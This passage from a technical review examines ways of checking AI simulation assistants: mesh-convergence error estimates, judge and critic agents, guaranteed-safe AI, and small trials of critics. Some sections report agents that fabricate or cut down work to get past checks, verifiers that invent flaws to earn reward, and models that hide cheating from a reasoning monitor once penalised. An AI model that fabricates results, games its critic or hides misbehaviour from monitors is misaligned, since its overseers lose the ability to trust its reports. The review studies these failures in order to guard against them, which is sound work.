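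|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 s | 1.052% | 3.315% |
| 80 | 0.25 s | 0.993% | 3.089% |
| 80 | 0.0625 s | 0.334% | 1.070% |

Doubling the number of cells hardly reduced the error, because most of it came from the time steps. Someone who refined only the mesh would have seen the results barely change and might have concluded that almost no error was left.

This test verifies GEOS for one fluid in a simple column, but not for gas and water near a fault, for which no exact solution is available.

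Agreement with another simulation is weaker evidence. Taverniers and colleagues reran an expert's input file for a published benchmark that follows stored carbon dioxide for 1,000 years, and compared the results with an official GEOS submission. The two histories of mobile gas in one region differed by only 1.6%, but the rerun ended with 3.24 times as much carbon dioxide in the seal. Taverniers and colleagues calculated their totals from results saved every five years, while the official totals were calculated inside the simulator. The discrepancy could therefore come from the simulation, the extraction of the results, or both.

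### Estimating the error from three meshes

When a problem has no exact solution, an engineer can estimate the numerical error by running it on successively finer meshes. For example, a simulation might return 0.928 on a coarse mesh, 0.961 when the spacing is halved, and 0.970 when it is halved again.

If the meshes are fine enough, the error shrinks as a power of the spacing *h*:

*f*(*h*) ≈ *f*\* + *C* *h*ᵖ

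Here *f*\* is the exact solution of the equations, *C* is a constant and *p* is the *order* of convergence. Each halving of the spacing divides the error by 2ᵖ. It also divides the difference between successive results by 2ᵖ, so

2ᵖ = (0.961 − 0.928) / (0.970 − 0.961) = 0.033 / 0.009 ≈ 3.67

and *p* = ln 3.67 / ln 2 ≈ 1.87. If the numerical method should have an order of 2, this is close enough to suggest that it is working as intended.

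The error left on the finest mesh is about

0.009 / (3.67 − 1) ≈ 0.0034

which puts the exact solution near 0.973. Engineers usually multiply the estimated error by a safety factor, commonly 1.25 when they have three meshes. This gives 0.0042, or about 0.4% of the result. The *grid convergence index* is the usual name for this percentage.

Ordinary code can do all of this, and it can also detect when the method does not apply. If the third result were 0.950, the values would rise and then fall, and the formula would require the logarithm of a negative number. The code should then treat the error estimate as missing and not accept the result. The inputs also need enough digits, because rounding them to three decimals, as in this example, leaves the order anywhere between about 1.7 and 2.1.

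Stopping as soon as two runs agree, as the conventional scan in Cao and colleagues' tests does, is safe when convergence is fast. In the example, the last two results differ by 0.009 and the remaining error is 0.0034. But if the order of convergence were 0.5, the same difference would leave an error of 0.009 / (1.41 − 1) ≈ 0.022, more than twice the difference.

Checking a result on three meshes takes much less extra computation if the planned run uses the finest one. In three dimensions, halving the spacing gives eight times as many cells, and if the time step has to be halved too, the run needs about 16 times as much computation. Adding two finer meshes would therefore take about 270 times as much computation as the planned run, while adding two coarser ones would take only 1/16 + 1/256 as much, or about 7%. An assistant could run the two coarser meshes routinely, as long as they still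 represent the important features.

An error estimate would also help set the tolerances for other checks. The GEOS system uses the same tolerances for every mesh and time step. A 1% tolerance for the difference between two runs is reasonable if each has a numerical error of 0.4%. If the error were 5%, two equally good runs on different meshes could fail the comparison. Taverniers and colleagues plan to base their tolerances on error estimates.

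A mesh study measures only one source of error, as the draining column showed for time steps. It also doesn't check the equations or inputs, so the simulation that injected 10 kg/s would converge even though its schedule was wrong.

### A mathematical check for generated solvers

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, tries to automate this kind of numerical analysis. The problem is harder than in GEOS because a language model writes the solver as well as the input. The system works as follows:

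1. A planning agent turns the request into a file with six entries: the domain, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the quantities to compute and the tolerance.
2. The "Judge" applies five tests to this plan. It checks that the units agree, that the boundary and starting conditions are compatible, that the problem has a unique and stable solution which the chosen method can approach, that the type of problem is right, and that the necessary resolution is affordable. A plan that fails goes back for redesign up to three times, or the system rejects the request.
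3. Another agent writes the solver and runs it.
4. The Judge audits the result for conservation, symmetry, physical limits and how closely it satisfies the equations.

The paper gives a second list of the five tests, which includes the rate of convergence and leaves out affordability, so the exact design is unclear.

One stability test limits a simulation's time step, and code can calculate that limit before anything runs. In many methods that compute each time step directly from the last, a wave must not cross more than one cell per step. For a sound wave moving at 1,500 m/s through cells 10 m wide, the time step can be at most 10 / 1,500 ≈ 0.0067 seconds.

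The system also provides a bound on the total error. If step *k* of the calculation introduces an error ε*ₖ*, and later steps can magnify it by at most *Lₖ*, then

total error ≤ Σ *Lₖ* ε*ₖ*

Suppose one step introduces an error of 0.001 that later steps can magnify up to tenfold, and the last step adds 0.002. The total error is then at most 10 × 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.012. This bound assumes that the language model's plan describes the right problem.

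Yang tested the system on 134 cases: 12 used to develop it, 72 from outside scientists and 50 designed to cause trouble. Without the Judge, 56 cases (42%) produced silent errors. The tests before the run reduced this to 8 (6%), and the audit reduced it to 2 (1.5%). In one medical imaging example, a solver without the Judge used a scanner rotation of 360° instead of 180°. The image had doubled edges and 5,326 physically impossible negative values, which simple code can detect.

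The 72 outside tasks are the best evidence, because 12 scientists from 12 institutions chose problems they had already solved, and an independent coordinator collected them all before the system ran any. Yang reports success on 64 (89%), compared with 53% without the Judge. Six of the 64 had a quality flag, and five of those flags were resolved only after consultation, so the system completed 58 tasks (81%) without a flag. It correctly rejected three others because they had no well-defined solution. Of the remaining five, two had ambiguous descriptions, two ran out of memory and one gave a wrong answer.

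The headline figures warrant caution. Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the system, a conflict of interest the paper acknowledges. Three outside researchers repeated the 12 development problems, but not the 72 tasks. The breakdown of the 42% is also odd, because the cases designed to be difficult apparently had a lower silent error rate than the ordinary ones. The paper gives rates of 42% for the development problems and 47% for the outside tasks, which leaves about 17 errors among the 50 difficult cases, or 34%.

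Errors can also come from the planning agent, which wrote the wrong equations for 4 of 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete requests. The Judge flagged all four because the units disagreed or a value was unphysical. Redesign fixed three, and the fourth needed human intervention. (The paper elsewhere gives the Judge's catch rate as 75%, perhaps counting only the three that redesign fixed.) A wrong equation with consistent units and realistic values would probably have passed.

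The two remaining silent errors were both near *bifurcations*, where a small change in conditions leads to a very different solution. For example, a thin column buckles to one side when its ends are pressed hard enough. A perfectly straight column also satisfies the equations, but it is unstable, so a real column would not stay straight. A solver can return the straight solution and still conserve every quantity. The magnification factor *L* also grows without limit near the critical load, which makes the error bound useless there.

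Yang proposes rerunning such a problem with its parameters 5% higher and lower, and flagging it if the solution changes by more than half. Neither this check nor two similar ones had been implemented, and only ten of the test cases targeted this kind of failure. Yang therefore regards 1.5% as a lower limit on the rate of such failures.

Two smaller tests show how a well-verified simulation can still be poorly validated. In one, the system calculated how long a mixture of methane and air takes to ignite. Its simulation conserved mass to within one part in a trillion, but the results differed from laboratory measurements by 6.3% on average, compared with 3.8% for an expert's simulation. In the other, the system modelled the spread of COVID-19 in eight American counties. The audit flagged none of the eight, yet the average error in the timing of the peak was 12.4%, above the target of 10%. Yang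 attributes this to the type of epidemic model rather than the numerical method, so no check on the mathematics could have found it.

### From checks to guarantees

All the checks so far test single runs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee that it will behave safely. The guarantee needs three parts. A *world model* describes how the system can affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a reliable upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome, so it need not be absolute.

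Suppose an AI system controls the injection rate at a storage site and must keep the pressure below 30 MPa. According to the world model, the pressure starts between 20 and 21 MPa and rises by between 1.5 and 2.5 MPa for each kg/s of injection. If the system can inject at most 2 kg/s, the pressure cannot exceed

21 + 2 × 2.5 = 26 MPa

This covers every case that the world model allows, while a simulation covers only one.

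But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If an unmapped fault closes off part of the reservoir, the pressure might actually rise by 5 MPa for each kg/s and reach 21 + 2 × 5 = 31 MPa. It would then exceed the limit even though the proof contained no mistake.

The proposal deals with this partly by using a cautious model instead of an exact one. The world model can be a set of models or a probability distribution over them, and it needs only the detail that matters for the specification. The definition also requires it, where feasible, to allow for more possible effects than the real system has. In the example, a cautious geologist could raise the upper estimate to 5 MPa for each kg/s. The verifier would then reject a rate of 2 kg/s, and the system would have to stay below (30 − 21) / 5 = 1.8 kg/s.

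This works well for uncertainty that someone has thought of, though it slows injection. It works much less well against a fault that nobody considered, because no one knows how wide to make the range. Measuring the real pressure and closing the well when it leaves the predicted range would help, but only for problems that develop slowly enough to stop.

Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original aim in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could have real economic value in fields where safety is critical. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, a dedicated team was to work on the project from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

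ARIA cancelled the selection of that team in November 2025, shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). By then, Dalrymple expected ordinary progress in AI to soon supply many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop. In 2026 the programme is expanding its work on mathematical tools for checking AI systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* at first listed cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely applications, but the updated plan concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

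ARIA stopped the work before anyone had tested the original idea, so the change of plan is not evidence that the idea fails. The new applications are also easier to model. People wrote the rules that software follows, so a world model of a program can be nearly exact, while nobody has a comparable description of the rock under a storage site.

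## Using a language model as critic of intermediate steps

A language model used as a critic can catch mistakes that ordinary code misses because nobody has written a rule for them. It can, for example, compare a script with the simulator's manual, even if nobody prepared the two for comparison. In one test of Paimon, Park and colleagues' system for simulating atoms, the agent had to prepare a thermal conductivity calculation for the simulator LAMMPS. It often left out the "virial" option, which the heat-flow calculation requires. LAMMPS accepts the script without this option and finishes the run, so a syntax check cannot expose the mistake. The critic detected that the script did not match the manual page on heat flux, and the agent then added the option.

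Developers who know about this mistake can write a rule to catch it, which takes less compute than running a critic. A critic is more useful for mistakes nobody has seen yet.

A language model critic can also check whether a plan suits its purpose. Suppose a geologist asks whether stored carbon dioxide will leak, and the plan simulates a block of rock whose boundaries let nothing out. Every value in the input file may be normal and mass will balance, but the simulation cannot answer the question. A critic that reads the question and the plan together might catch this.

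A critic may give different verdicts on the same script, unlike a coded test, and it can also flag correct work as wrong. It therefore makes sense to run the coded checks first. In Paimon, LAMMPS tests each script's syntax before the critic reviews it.

### Design choices

A critic can review a job before the system submits it or after it finishes. An early review can save hours of computing, but the critic can catch a strange result only after the job has run.

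Developers also decide what the critic sees. The agent's full history shows how it reached its answer, but includes its justifications, which may persuade the critic. Saved files are more reliable evidence than these justifications. Some critics can only read the material they are given, while others can open files or run small tests. Developers must also decide what happens after a rejection and how many times the agent may try again.

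Four systems show how much these choices vary. Two are Paimon and the cylinder-flow system of Vishwasrao and colleagues. *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, Residual Agents (RA), which tries to reproduce figures from published quantum physics papers. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) describes the fourth, MechSim, which explains simulation results to decision-makers.

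| System | When the critic reviews | What it works from | Can it test anything? | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Before a LAMMPS job; at the end of other subtasks | The agent's full history | No | Revision, within a small limit |
| RA | After each part of the plan, and sometimes during a run | The paper, the task and the execution records | Yes, with small experiments | Repair or a new approach, until time runs out |
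| Cylinder flow | After each round of surrogate runs | The file of results | It can read the file | More runs, up to a limit |
| MechSim | After the explanation is written | A map of the simulator, its results and the literature | It uses results from repeated simulations | Revision of the explanation |

### Paimon's committee

Paimon's committee consists of two separate calls to GPT-5. Each critic receives the agent's instruction, every tool call it made and what the tools returned. It then casts one of four votes:

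- *Pass*: the agent followed its instruction, and the critic found no error.
- *Concern*: something may be wrong, for example because the agent never inspected the files it is reporting on.
- *Reject*: the work contains a definite error.
- *Malicious*: the agent recognises that it has failed but fabricates results to get past the coded checks.

One Malicious vote fails the subtask. One Reject vote sends the work back for revision, and so does a share of Concern votes above 0.5. With two critics, Concern votes alone trigger a revision only if both critics cast them, because one vote is exactly half.

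In what Park and colleagues call voting, either critic can block the work with one Reject vote. This makes errors less likely to get through, but correct work more likely to be sent back.

When the critics request a revision, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, combines their objections into one message, and the agent tries to fix the problems. The critics get two turns. If they still object after the second, the subtask fails and Paimon restarts it once, as usual.

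Park and colleagues measured the committee's effect by having an automated grader mark 100 scripts for each version of the system. Adding the committee raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95% on the thermal conductivity task, largely by catching the missing virial option. On the harder task of depositing copper atoms on a surface, the share rose from 19% to 34%.

These figures are for scripts that had already passed the committee in a test that allowed up to ten restarts per subtask. Under the normal limit of one restart, more subtasks might end without an accepted script. Five of the 100 thermal conductivity scripts that passed were still wrong.

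The critics in this test were also stronger than the agent they reviewed, which ran on GPT-5-mini, so part of the improvement may come from having a better model check the work. The version that reached 64% on the copper task used GPT-5.4 for everything, so the agent and its critics changed together. The test therefore doesn't show how much a critic helps an equally capable agent.

The lithium-ion workflow gives more direct evidence about silent errors. Without the committee, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed with a diffusivity (a measure of how fast the ions spread) that was wrong but within a factor of two of the right value, an error a user would probably not notice. With the committee, the share fell to 7.5%. This drop accounts for about 70% of the committee's total improvement at that stage, so most of the failures it prevented there were silent.

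The committee reviews only the agents that operate the software packages, not the planner. In one of the 30 full runs, the planner reported an unreliable diffusivity without a warning, and no critic reviewed its output.

### A critic that can run experiments

RA has to work out a published method from the paper, write the code and reproduce a figure. A planner divides the task into parts, an executor carries out each part, and a critic reviews it. All three use the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in separate sessions.

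The critic checks whether each reported number comes from saved code and data, whether the method matches the paper, and whether the part is complete. It mostly reads, but it can run small tests. It can pass the work, return it for a specific repair or call for a new approach. If the cause of a failure is unclear or repairs keep failing, the system proceeds as follows:

1. Three new agents each propose a cause and test it with a small numerical experiment.
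2. Three critic sessions discard any proposal that breaks the task's fixed requirements, replaces a prescribed method, or has nothing in its favour except a closer match to the published figure.
3. They rank the remaining proposals by majority vote.
4. A new executor starts again from the winning diagnosis and can reuse the saved code.

One task shows why it helps to let a critic inspect records. The paper described a way to estimate an unknown quantity with a quantum computer, using longer and longer circuits. Longer circuits give more information per run until noise destroys the signal. A parameter β controls how fast they grow, with about *k*^((1−β)/(2β)) steps in round *k*. For a target error ε below the noise strength γ, the method requires

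β ≥ 1 − log γ / log(ε/*c*)

where *c* is a constant that RA set to 1. If γ is 0.001 and ε is 0.0001, β must be at least 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. At this limit, round 10 uses about 31 steps. With β = 0.1, it would use more than 31,000. Each step calls a noisy operation twice, and *q* calls reduce the signal by a factor of e^(−γ*q*). After 31 steps about 94% of the signal remains, but after 31,000 there is practically nothing left.

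RA's executor at first ignored this limit and found a cost that was too low. When its curve disagreed with the published one, it attributed the difference to the paper. The critic checked the recorded circuit lengths against the method, found that they broke the limit and sent the work back. The corrected cost was roughly ten times higher near ε = 0.0001 and matched the paper much better. DeepSeek's own agent software, DSH, had failed the same task without RA's critic, reporting success even though it had recorded a similar discrepancy.

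DSH reproduced the results of 40 of 59 papers (68%), and RA, which used DSH as its executor, reproduced those of 50 (85%). Du and colleagues report that RA succeeded on 13 papers where DSH had failed, so it must also have failed on about three where DSH had succeeded.

The gain can't be attributed to the critic alone, because RA also had a planner and a memory of lessons from earlier failures, which a human expert had approved. Those lessons came from the five hardest papers, which are among the 59. On the other 54 papers, the gain was at least 9 percentage points, compared with 17 on the full set. It would be 9 if RA solved all five of the hardest papers and DSH solved none, which would leave scores of 45 and 40 on the rest.

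RA's critic rejected more than half of the intermediate results, and 90% of the successful tasks (about 45) involved at least one correction. These included all 13 tasks that DSH had failed, but DSH had solved the other 32 or so without a separate critic. Some of the corrections on those tasks may have fixed mistakes that the model would have found by itself, and others may have been unnecessary, so a high rejection rate does not show that a critic is right.

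A critic that compares work with a document also depends on the document being correct. According to one of the papers, its machine-learning model considered a single feature at each decision, but the released code considered all of them. Agents that followed the text lost most of the reported advantage. A critic with only the text would have rejected the setting that works. Du and colleagues found problems with the paper or with their own task description in 18 of the 60 papers they started with, and needed experts to resolve them.

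### Recomputing values from stored files

The cylinder-flow system of Vishwasrao and colleagues guards against a narrower danger, a language model reporting a number that no simulation produced. Its critic must use a tool to open the stored results file and compute from it the best spacing and position to report, instead of receiving a summary. If the file lacks the evidence, the critic must ask for more runs. Ordinary code runs the surrogate and the analysis, and a reporting tool builds the final tables and plots from the same file, so a language model has little opportunity to introduce a number of its own.

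The requirement that the critic use the results file is an instruction in its prompt. The code that ends the search checks only that the file is not empty and that either the critic has declared the task solved or the limit on rounds has been reached. A critic that skipped the calculation could still end the search, so Vishwasrao and colleagues overstate when they say that this design ensures the critic cannot accept fabricated values. Code could enforce the requirement by recomputing the best values and comparing them with the critic's.

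Much of this critic's work does not need a language model, because simple calculations can check whether the rear cylinder is in the right place and whether each range of spacings contains a valid run. Its judgement matters more when it assesses whether the best position changes smoothly with the spacing. A critic biased towards smooth trends might reject the jump near a spacing of 7 diameters as an error, although the solver confirmed it. The better response is to request more runs there, which the prompt allows. Vishwasrao and colleagues did not measure how often the critic's judgements were correct.

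### Checking an explanation against the simulator

A correct simulation can still lead to a wrong explanation. Suppose an epidemic model predicts that closing schools lowers the peak number of infections. A language model may attribute this to children infecting each other less, even though most of the effect in the epidemic model comes from parents staying at home.

MechSim first builds a map of each simulator, with variables as points and the processes that connect them as lines. It adds the simulator's assumptions and records of its runs. An agent then writes an explanation as a set of claims, each supported by a path through the map. A verification agent applies three checks:

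- *Structural consistency*: the path behind each claim must exist in the map.
- *Evidence grounding*: the claim must agree with the simulator's results and with the scientific literature that the system has retrieved.
- *Empirical support*: where possible, repeated simulations must confirm that the proposed cause matters.

For the last check, another agent changes one parameter or assumption φ and runs the simulator again:

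Sensitivity(φ) = E[*y* | φ = φ₂] − E[*y* | φ = φ₁]

Here *y* is a result such as the peak number of infections. The formula uses averages because the inputs are uncertain. Suppose closing schools lowers the peak by 2,000 infections in the normal model and by 1,900 when the model has no infections between children. The explanation about children then accounts for only about 100 of the 2,000, so the verification agent should send it back.

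A test of this kind gives the critic evidence that does not come from another language model's opinion. The structural check is weaker because language-model agents also build the map. If an agent adds a connection that the simulator does not contain, a false claim that relies on it can pass the check.

Yang and colleagues compared MechSim with three other ways of reasoning about the same simulation results, in tests on COVID-19, measles and supply chains. They report that the complete system, of which the verification agent is one part, gave better explanations and more reliable decisions.

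### Judging steps or outcomes

All four critics judge work before anyone knows whether the final answer is right. An early argument for this came from Ought, a research organisation that was building Elicit, an assistant for finding and summarising scientific papers. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) contrasted optimising a whole AI system for good final results with building it from steps that people understand and supervising those steps.

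Supervising outcomes requires somebody who can recognise a good result. This works for a game of chess, but not for a forecast that will take decades to test. A system optimised for a measured outcome may also learn to exploit flaws in the measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that supervising the steps largely avoids both problems, and that it would be useful for research long before AI systems became dangerous.

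The argument suits simulation assistants, whose users normally don't know the answer in advance. But people can supervise only methods they understand, and a system optimised for outcomes might find a better one. Steps that are sound individually can also give a wrong result when combined. In one of the quantum tasks, DSH estimated one physical quantity, calculated the exact value of a different one, and plotted the difference as the error of its method. A critic reviewing either calculation alone might have passed it. RA's planner avoided the mistake by specifying which quantity to use before it divided the work.

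*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training with feedback on final answers alone and training with feedback on steps, using school-level mathematics problems. Final-answer feedback gave about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels, but it left more faulty reasoning behind the correct answers. To reduce those faults, the researchers needed feedback on steps or a trained model that imitated it. Their best system cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the best earlier result, to 3.4%.

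*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model. One verifier was trained on these labels and another on final answers. For each problem, each verifier picked the solution it rated highest from 1,860 attempts. The step-trained verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the other verifier and 69.6% for a majority vote among the solutions. The two verifiers had different training data, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of step labels, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller controlled experiment.

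These results are dated, since current models solve most of the same problems without help. The distinction between a right answer and right reasoning still matters for simulation. For example, a simulation that gets the right stored mass from the wrong rock properties may give badly wrong results for the user's next question.

### Training a critic and checking its objections

The critics in Paimon, RA and the cylinder-flow system are general language models given a prompt. Researchers in mathematics have also trained models specifically to verify steps. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. Trained on only 1% of the step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, it outperformed verifiers trained on all of them, including on types of science and programming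 questions that were not in its training data. This is encouraging for fields such as reservoir simulation, where few experts are available to label steps.

During training, a critic can learn to give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward depended on matching the score from human experts. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the flaws.

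The researchers therefore trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They added its judgement to the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. Part of this rise may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

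A critic that invents flaws would be a serious problem in a simulation assistant. If it rejects a faulty script for the wrong reason, the agent may change a correct setting and leave the mistake in place. The critic should therefore cite a specific line of the script and a specific sentence of the manual, so that ordinary code can at least confirm that both exist.

A proof contains nearly everything a verifier needs to judge it, but whether a simulation step is correct can depend on what the user meant, which version of the software is installed and what an earlier program saved in a file. A verifier that scores well on proofs may therefore not score as well on simulation steps.

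### Shared blind spots

Adding a second critic helps most when it notices different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two critics misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. More generally, if each misses an error with probability *p* and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With ρ = 0.5, the share of errors that get past both critics is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. That is three times the 4% that would get past them if ρ were 0, although each critic is as good as before.

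Adding more critics may not solve the problem. For example, the correlation would be 0.5 if no critic could detect about 11% of errors and each critic independently missed 10% of the rest. A third critic would then reduce the share of errors that every critic misses only from 12% to 11.2%, and adding more could not bring it below 11%. If the critics were fully independent, a third would reduce that share from 4% to 0.8%.

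Paimon's committee calls the same model twice, and RA's executor and critics all share one model. Separate calls can catch a random mistake, and a fresh session is less likely to stick to an earlier line of reasoning, but neither adds knowledge that the model lacks. If GPT-5 is wrong about a LAMMPS option that the agent never looked up, both critics will probably be wrong about it too.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance on a question with four options. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they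 came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own.

Both studies used standard test questions. Their numbers cannot replace ρ in the formula, because choosing the same wrong answer is different from overlooking the same mistake in a script. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume independence.

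A critic may also fail by accepting what it reads too readily. Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the Virtual Lab, a group of language-model agents that designed small antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19. One agent's job was to criticise the others, yet the team said its agents were too agreeable. This is a reason to be careful about showing a critic the full history of the agent it is checking. In the quantum task, RA's executor produced a plausible explanation for its wrong curve, and the critic could reject it because it had a formula and recorded values to compare.

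A different kind of evidence may therefore be more useful than another opinion. A manual page can correct a mistaken belief about an option, and a small test run can show that a confident explanation is wrong. In another of the quantum tasks, RA calculated the exact reference values with code independent of its main simulation, so a bug in the simulation could not affect them. But the same language model wrote both programs, and it may have misread the paper in the same way both times.

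### Optimising against a critic

A model trained to get a critic's approval can learn to get it without doing better work, even with no intention to deceive. Suppose that 40% of a model's outputs are correct, 50% have flaws the critic notices, and 10% have flaws it misses. The critic passes 90% of the correct outputs, none of those with flaws it notices, and all of those with flaws it misses. Every round of training makes each kind of output more or less common in proportion to how often it passes.

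| Rounds of training | Correct | Hidden flaws | Share that the critic passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| 1 | 78% | 22% | 92% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% | 97% |

The first round removes the obvious errors, and quality nearly doubles. After that, outputs with flaws the critic misses have a slight advantage because they always pass, and they gradually come to dominate. Someone who looked only at the critic's pass rate would see steady progress. Real training is more complicated, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As they optimised a language model against a learned score, its quality by the standard that score was meant to approximate first rose and then fell.

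Penalising a model for what a critic finds in its reasoning can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one language model to look for cheating in another's written reasoning on programming tasks. When they strongly penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it. A critic that developers use only for detection remains more useful than one that also supplies the training signal.

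None of the four scientific systems retrains its language model against its critic. A milder version of the problem can still arise in a single run, when an agent revises its work until it passes the critic's review. Paimon limits this by allowing only two turns. RA allows repairs until time runs out, so it depends more on the quality of each review.

Agents take shortcuts even without pressure from a critic. Du and colleagues had a language model classify what went wrong in 266 failed runs from seven agent systems, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 59 of the runs, the agent had substituted or fabricated part of the work, and in 72, it had reduced the size, sampling or precision of the problem. Some runs had both faults. Still, the agents were often honest in their reports, 142 of which acknowledged the gap, while only 25 contradicted their own data. A critic could therefore catch many of these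 failures by reading the reports carefully, but it would have to open the files to catch the others.

A persuasive summary helps an agent much less when the critic checks files, because each number has to match the saved data and the code that produced it. These checks work best when the agent under review cannot write the data itself. In the cylinder-flow system, ordinary code fills the results file. RA's executor writes and runs its own code, so the critic must also read that code to check that it performs the right calculation. RA does not let the executor simply patch a result that contains fabricated or untraceable numbers.

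Hidden tests protect against another shortcut, in which an agent adjusts its work until it meets a known target. RA's final judge uses a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and has a list of reference values and tolerances that the planner, executor and critic never see. These three do see the published figure, so they could tune their settings until their curve matches it. The critics therefore discard any diagnosis supported only by a closer match.

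A hidden test loses some of its value each time its results guide further development. RA's stored lessons draw partly on the judge's feedback from the five development papers, so they may contain hints about the judge's criteria. Du and colleagues limited this by removing lessons specific to one paper, having an expert approve each change and freezing the memory before they tested the system on the other 54. A laboratory that keeps improving its assistant would need new test cases, because after enough rounds the system learns to satisfy the old ones, just as it can learn to satisfy a critic.

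## Testing the critic and the whole system

A critic can pass a faulty input, or it can raise a *false alarm* by rejecting or flagging a correct one. Most of the evidence so far shows only whether a system's results improved after developers added a critic, which combines the effects of both mistakes. To measure each mistake separately, developers have to test the critic on inputs whose faults they already know.

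### Matched pairs

One way to do this is with *matched pairs* of inputs:

1. Collect valid inputs, with the requests they answer, that nobody used while developing the critic.
2. Copy each input and put one defect into the copy, such as a stopping day that contradicts the request.
3. Run the coded checks on both versions, and keep the pair only if both pass. A defect that code already catches is no test of what the critic adds.
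4. Decide in advance how many defects the critic must find and how many valid inputs it must approve.
5. Run the critic on every input, and count a defect as found only if the critic identifies that defect.

The two inputs in a pair differ in one place, so a difference in verdict probably comes from the defect rather than something like the length of the file. The valid inputs matter as much as the defective ones, because a critic that objected to everything would pass a test made up only of defective inputs. Setting the thresholds before the test stops developers from deciding afterwards that whatever the critic achieved was good enough.

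### The GEOS critic trial

Taverniers and colleagues tested an optional critic for GEOS input files in this way, using 12 pairs of files, none from the cases used in development. The critic used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also writes parts of those files. Each defective file contradicted one requirement that the request stated explicitly and the coded checks did not cover. The critic reviewed the files before any simulation, so the trial needed no GEOS runs.

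| Measure | Required | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions identified | At least 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 75.8% to 100% |
| Valid files approved unchanged | At least 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1.5% to 35.4% |
| Edits to valid files | None | None | |
| Edits outside the defect | None | One | |

The critic sent the other 11 valid files to a person. It also proposed a correction for each defective file, and seven of the 12 corrections passed the existing checks. One of those seven changed an unrelated setting, which controls how often GEOS saves statistics. Because the critic had missed its thresholds, Taverniers and colleagues left it out of their main claims and switched it off in their main tests.

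In 11 of the 12 pairs, the critic objected to both files, so an objection by itself is almost no evidence that a file is faulty. The content of the objection may be more informative, since the critic named the right contradiction every time. Some of the referrals may have been reasonable, for example if a request was ambiguous. They still counted as failures, because a workflow can't run unattended if its critic stops nearly all valid work.

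The confidence intervals are wide because the trial was small. They are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. For a perfect score on *n* cases, the lower end of the 95% interval is

*n* / (*n* + 3.84)

With *n* = 12 this gives 75.8%, so the critic might still miss almost a quarter of such contradictions. The trial did not include errors that are consistent with the request, such as a default that nobody considered, so the critic might miss more of those.

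Twelve pairs were enough to reject this critic but would have been too few to show that a better one was reliable. If a critic had approved 11 of the 12 valid files and met the threshold, the interval for its approval rate would have run from 64.6% to 98.5%, so it could still have been flagging a third of all valid files. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 10%, a critic would have to approve 29 valid files in a row, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

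### Why other critics looked better

By contrast, the critics that Park and colleagues added to Paimon improved its scripts, for example from 72% to 95% correct on the thermal conductivity task. This doesn't conflict with the GEOS result, because the two tests measured different things. Paimon's agent responds to an objection by revising its script or starting again, so a false alarm uses some extra computing but doesn't need a person's attention. In the GEOS trial, a false alarm stopped the work until someone looked at it.

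A critic with a very high false alarm rate can produce an impressive improvement of the first kind. Suppose an agent writes a correct script 72% of the time, and a critic passes only 30% of the correct scripts and 4% of the wrong ones. If the agent starts afresh after every rejection, the share of correct scripts among those finally accepted is

0.72 × 0.30 / (0.72 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.04) ≈ 95%

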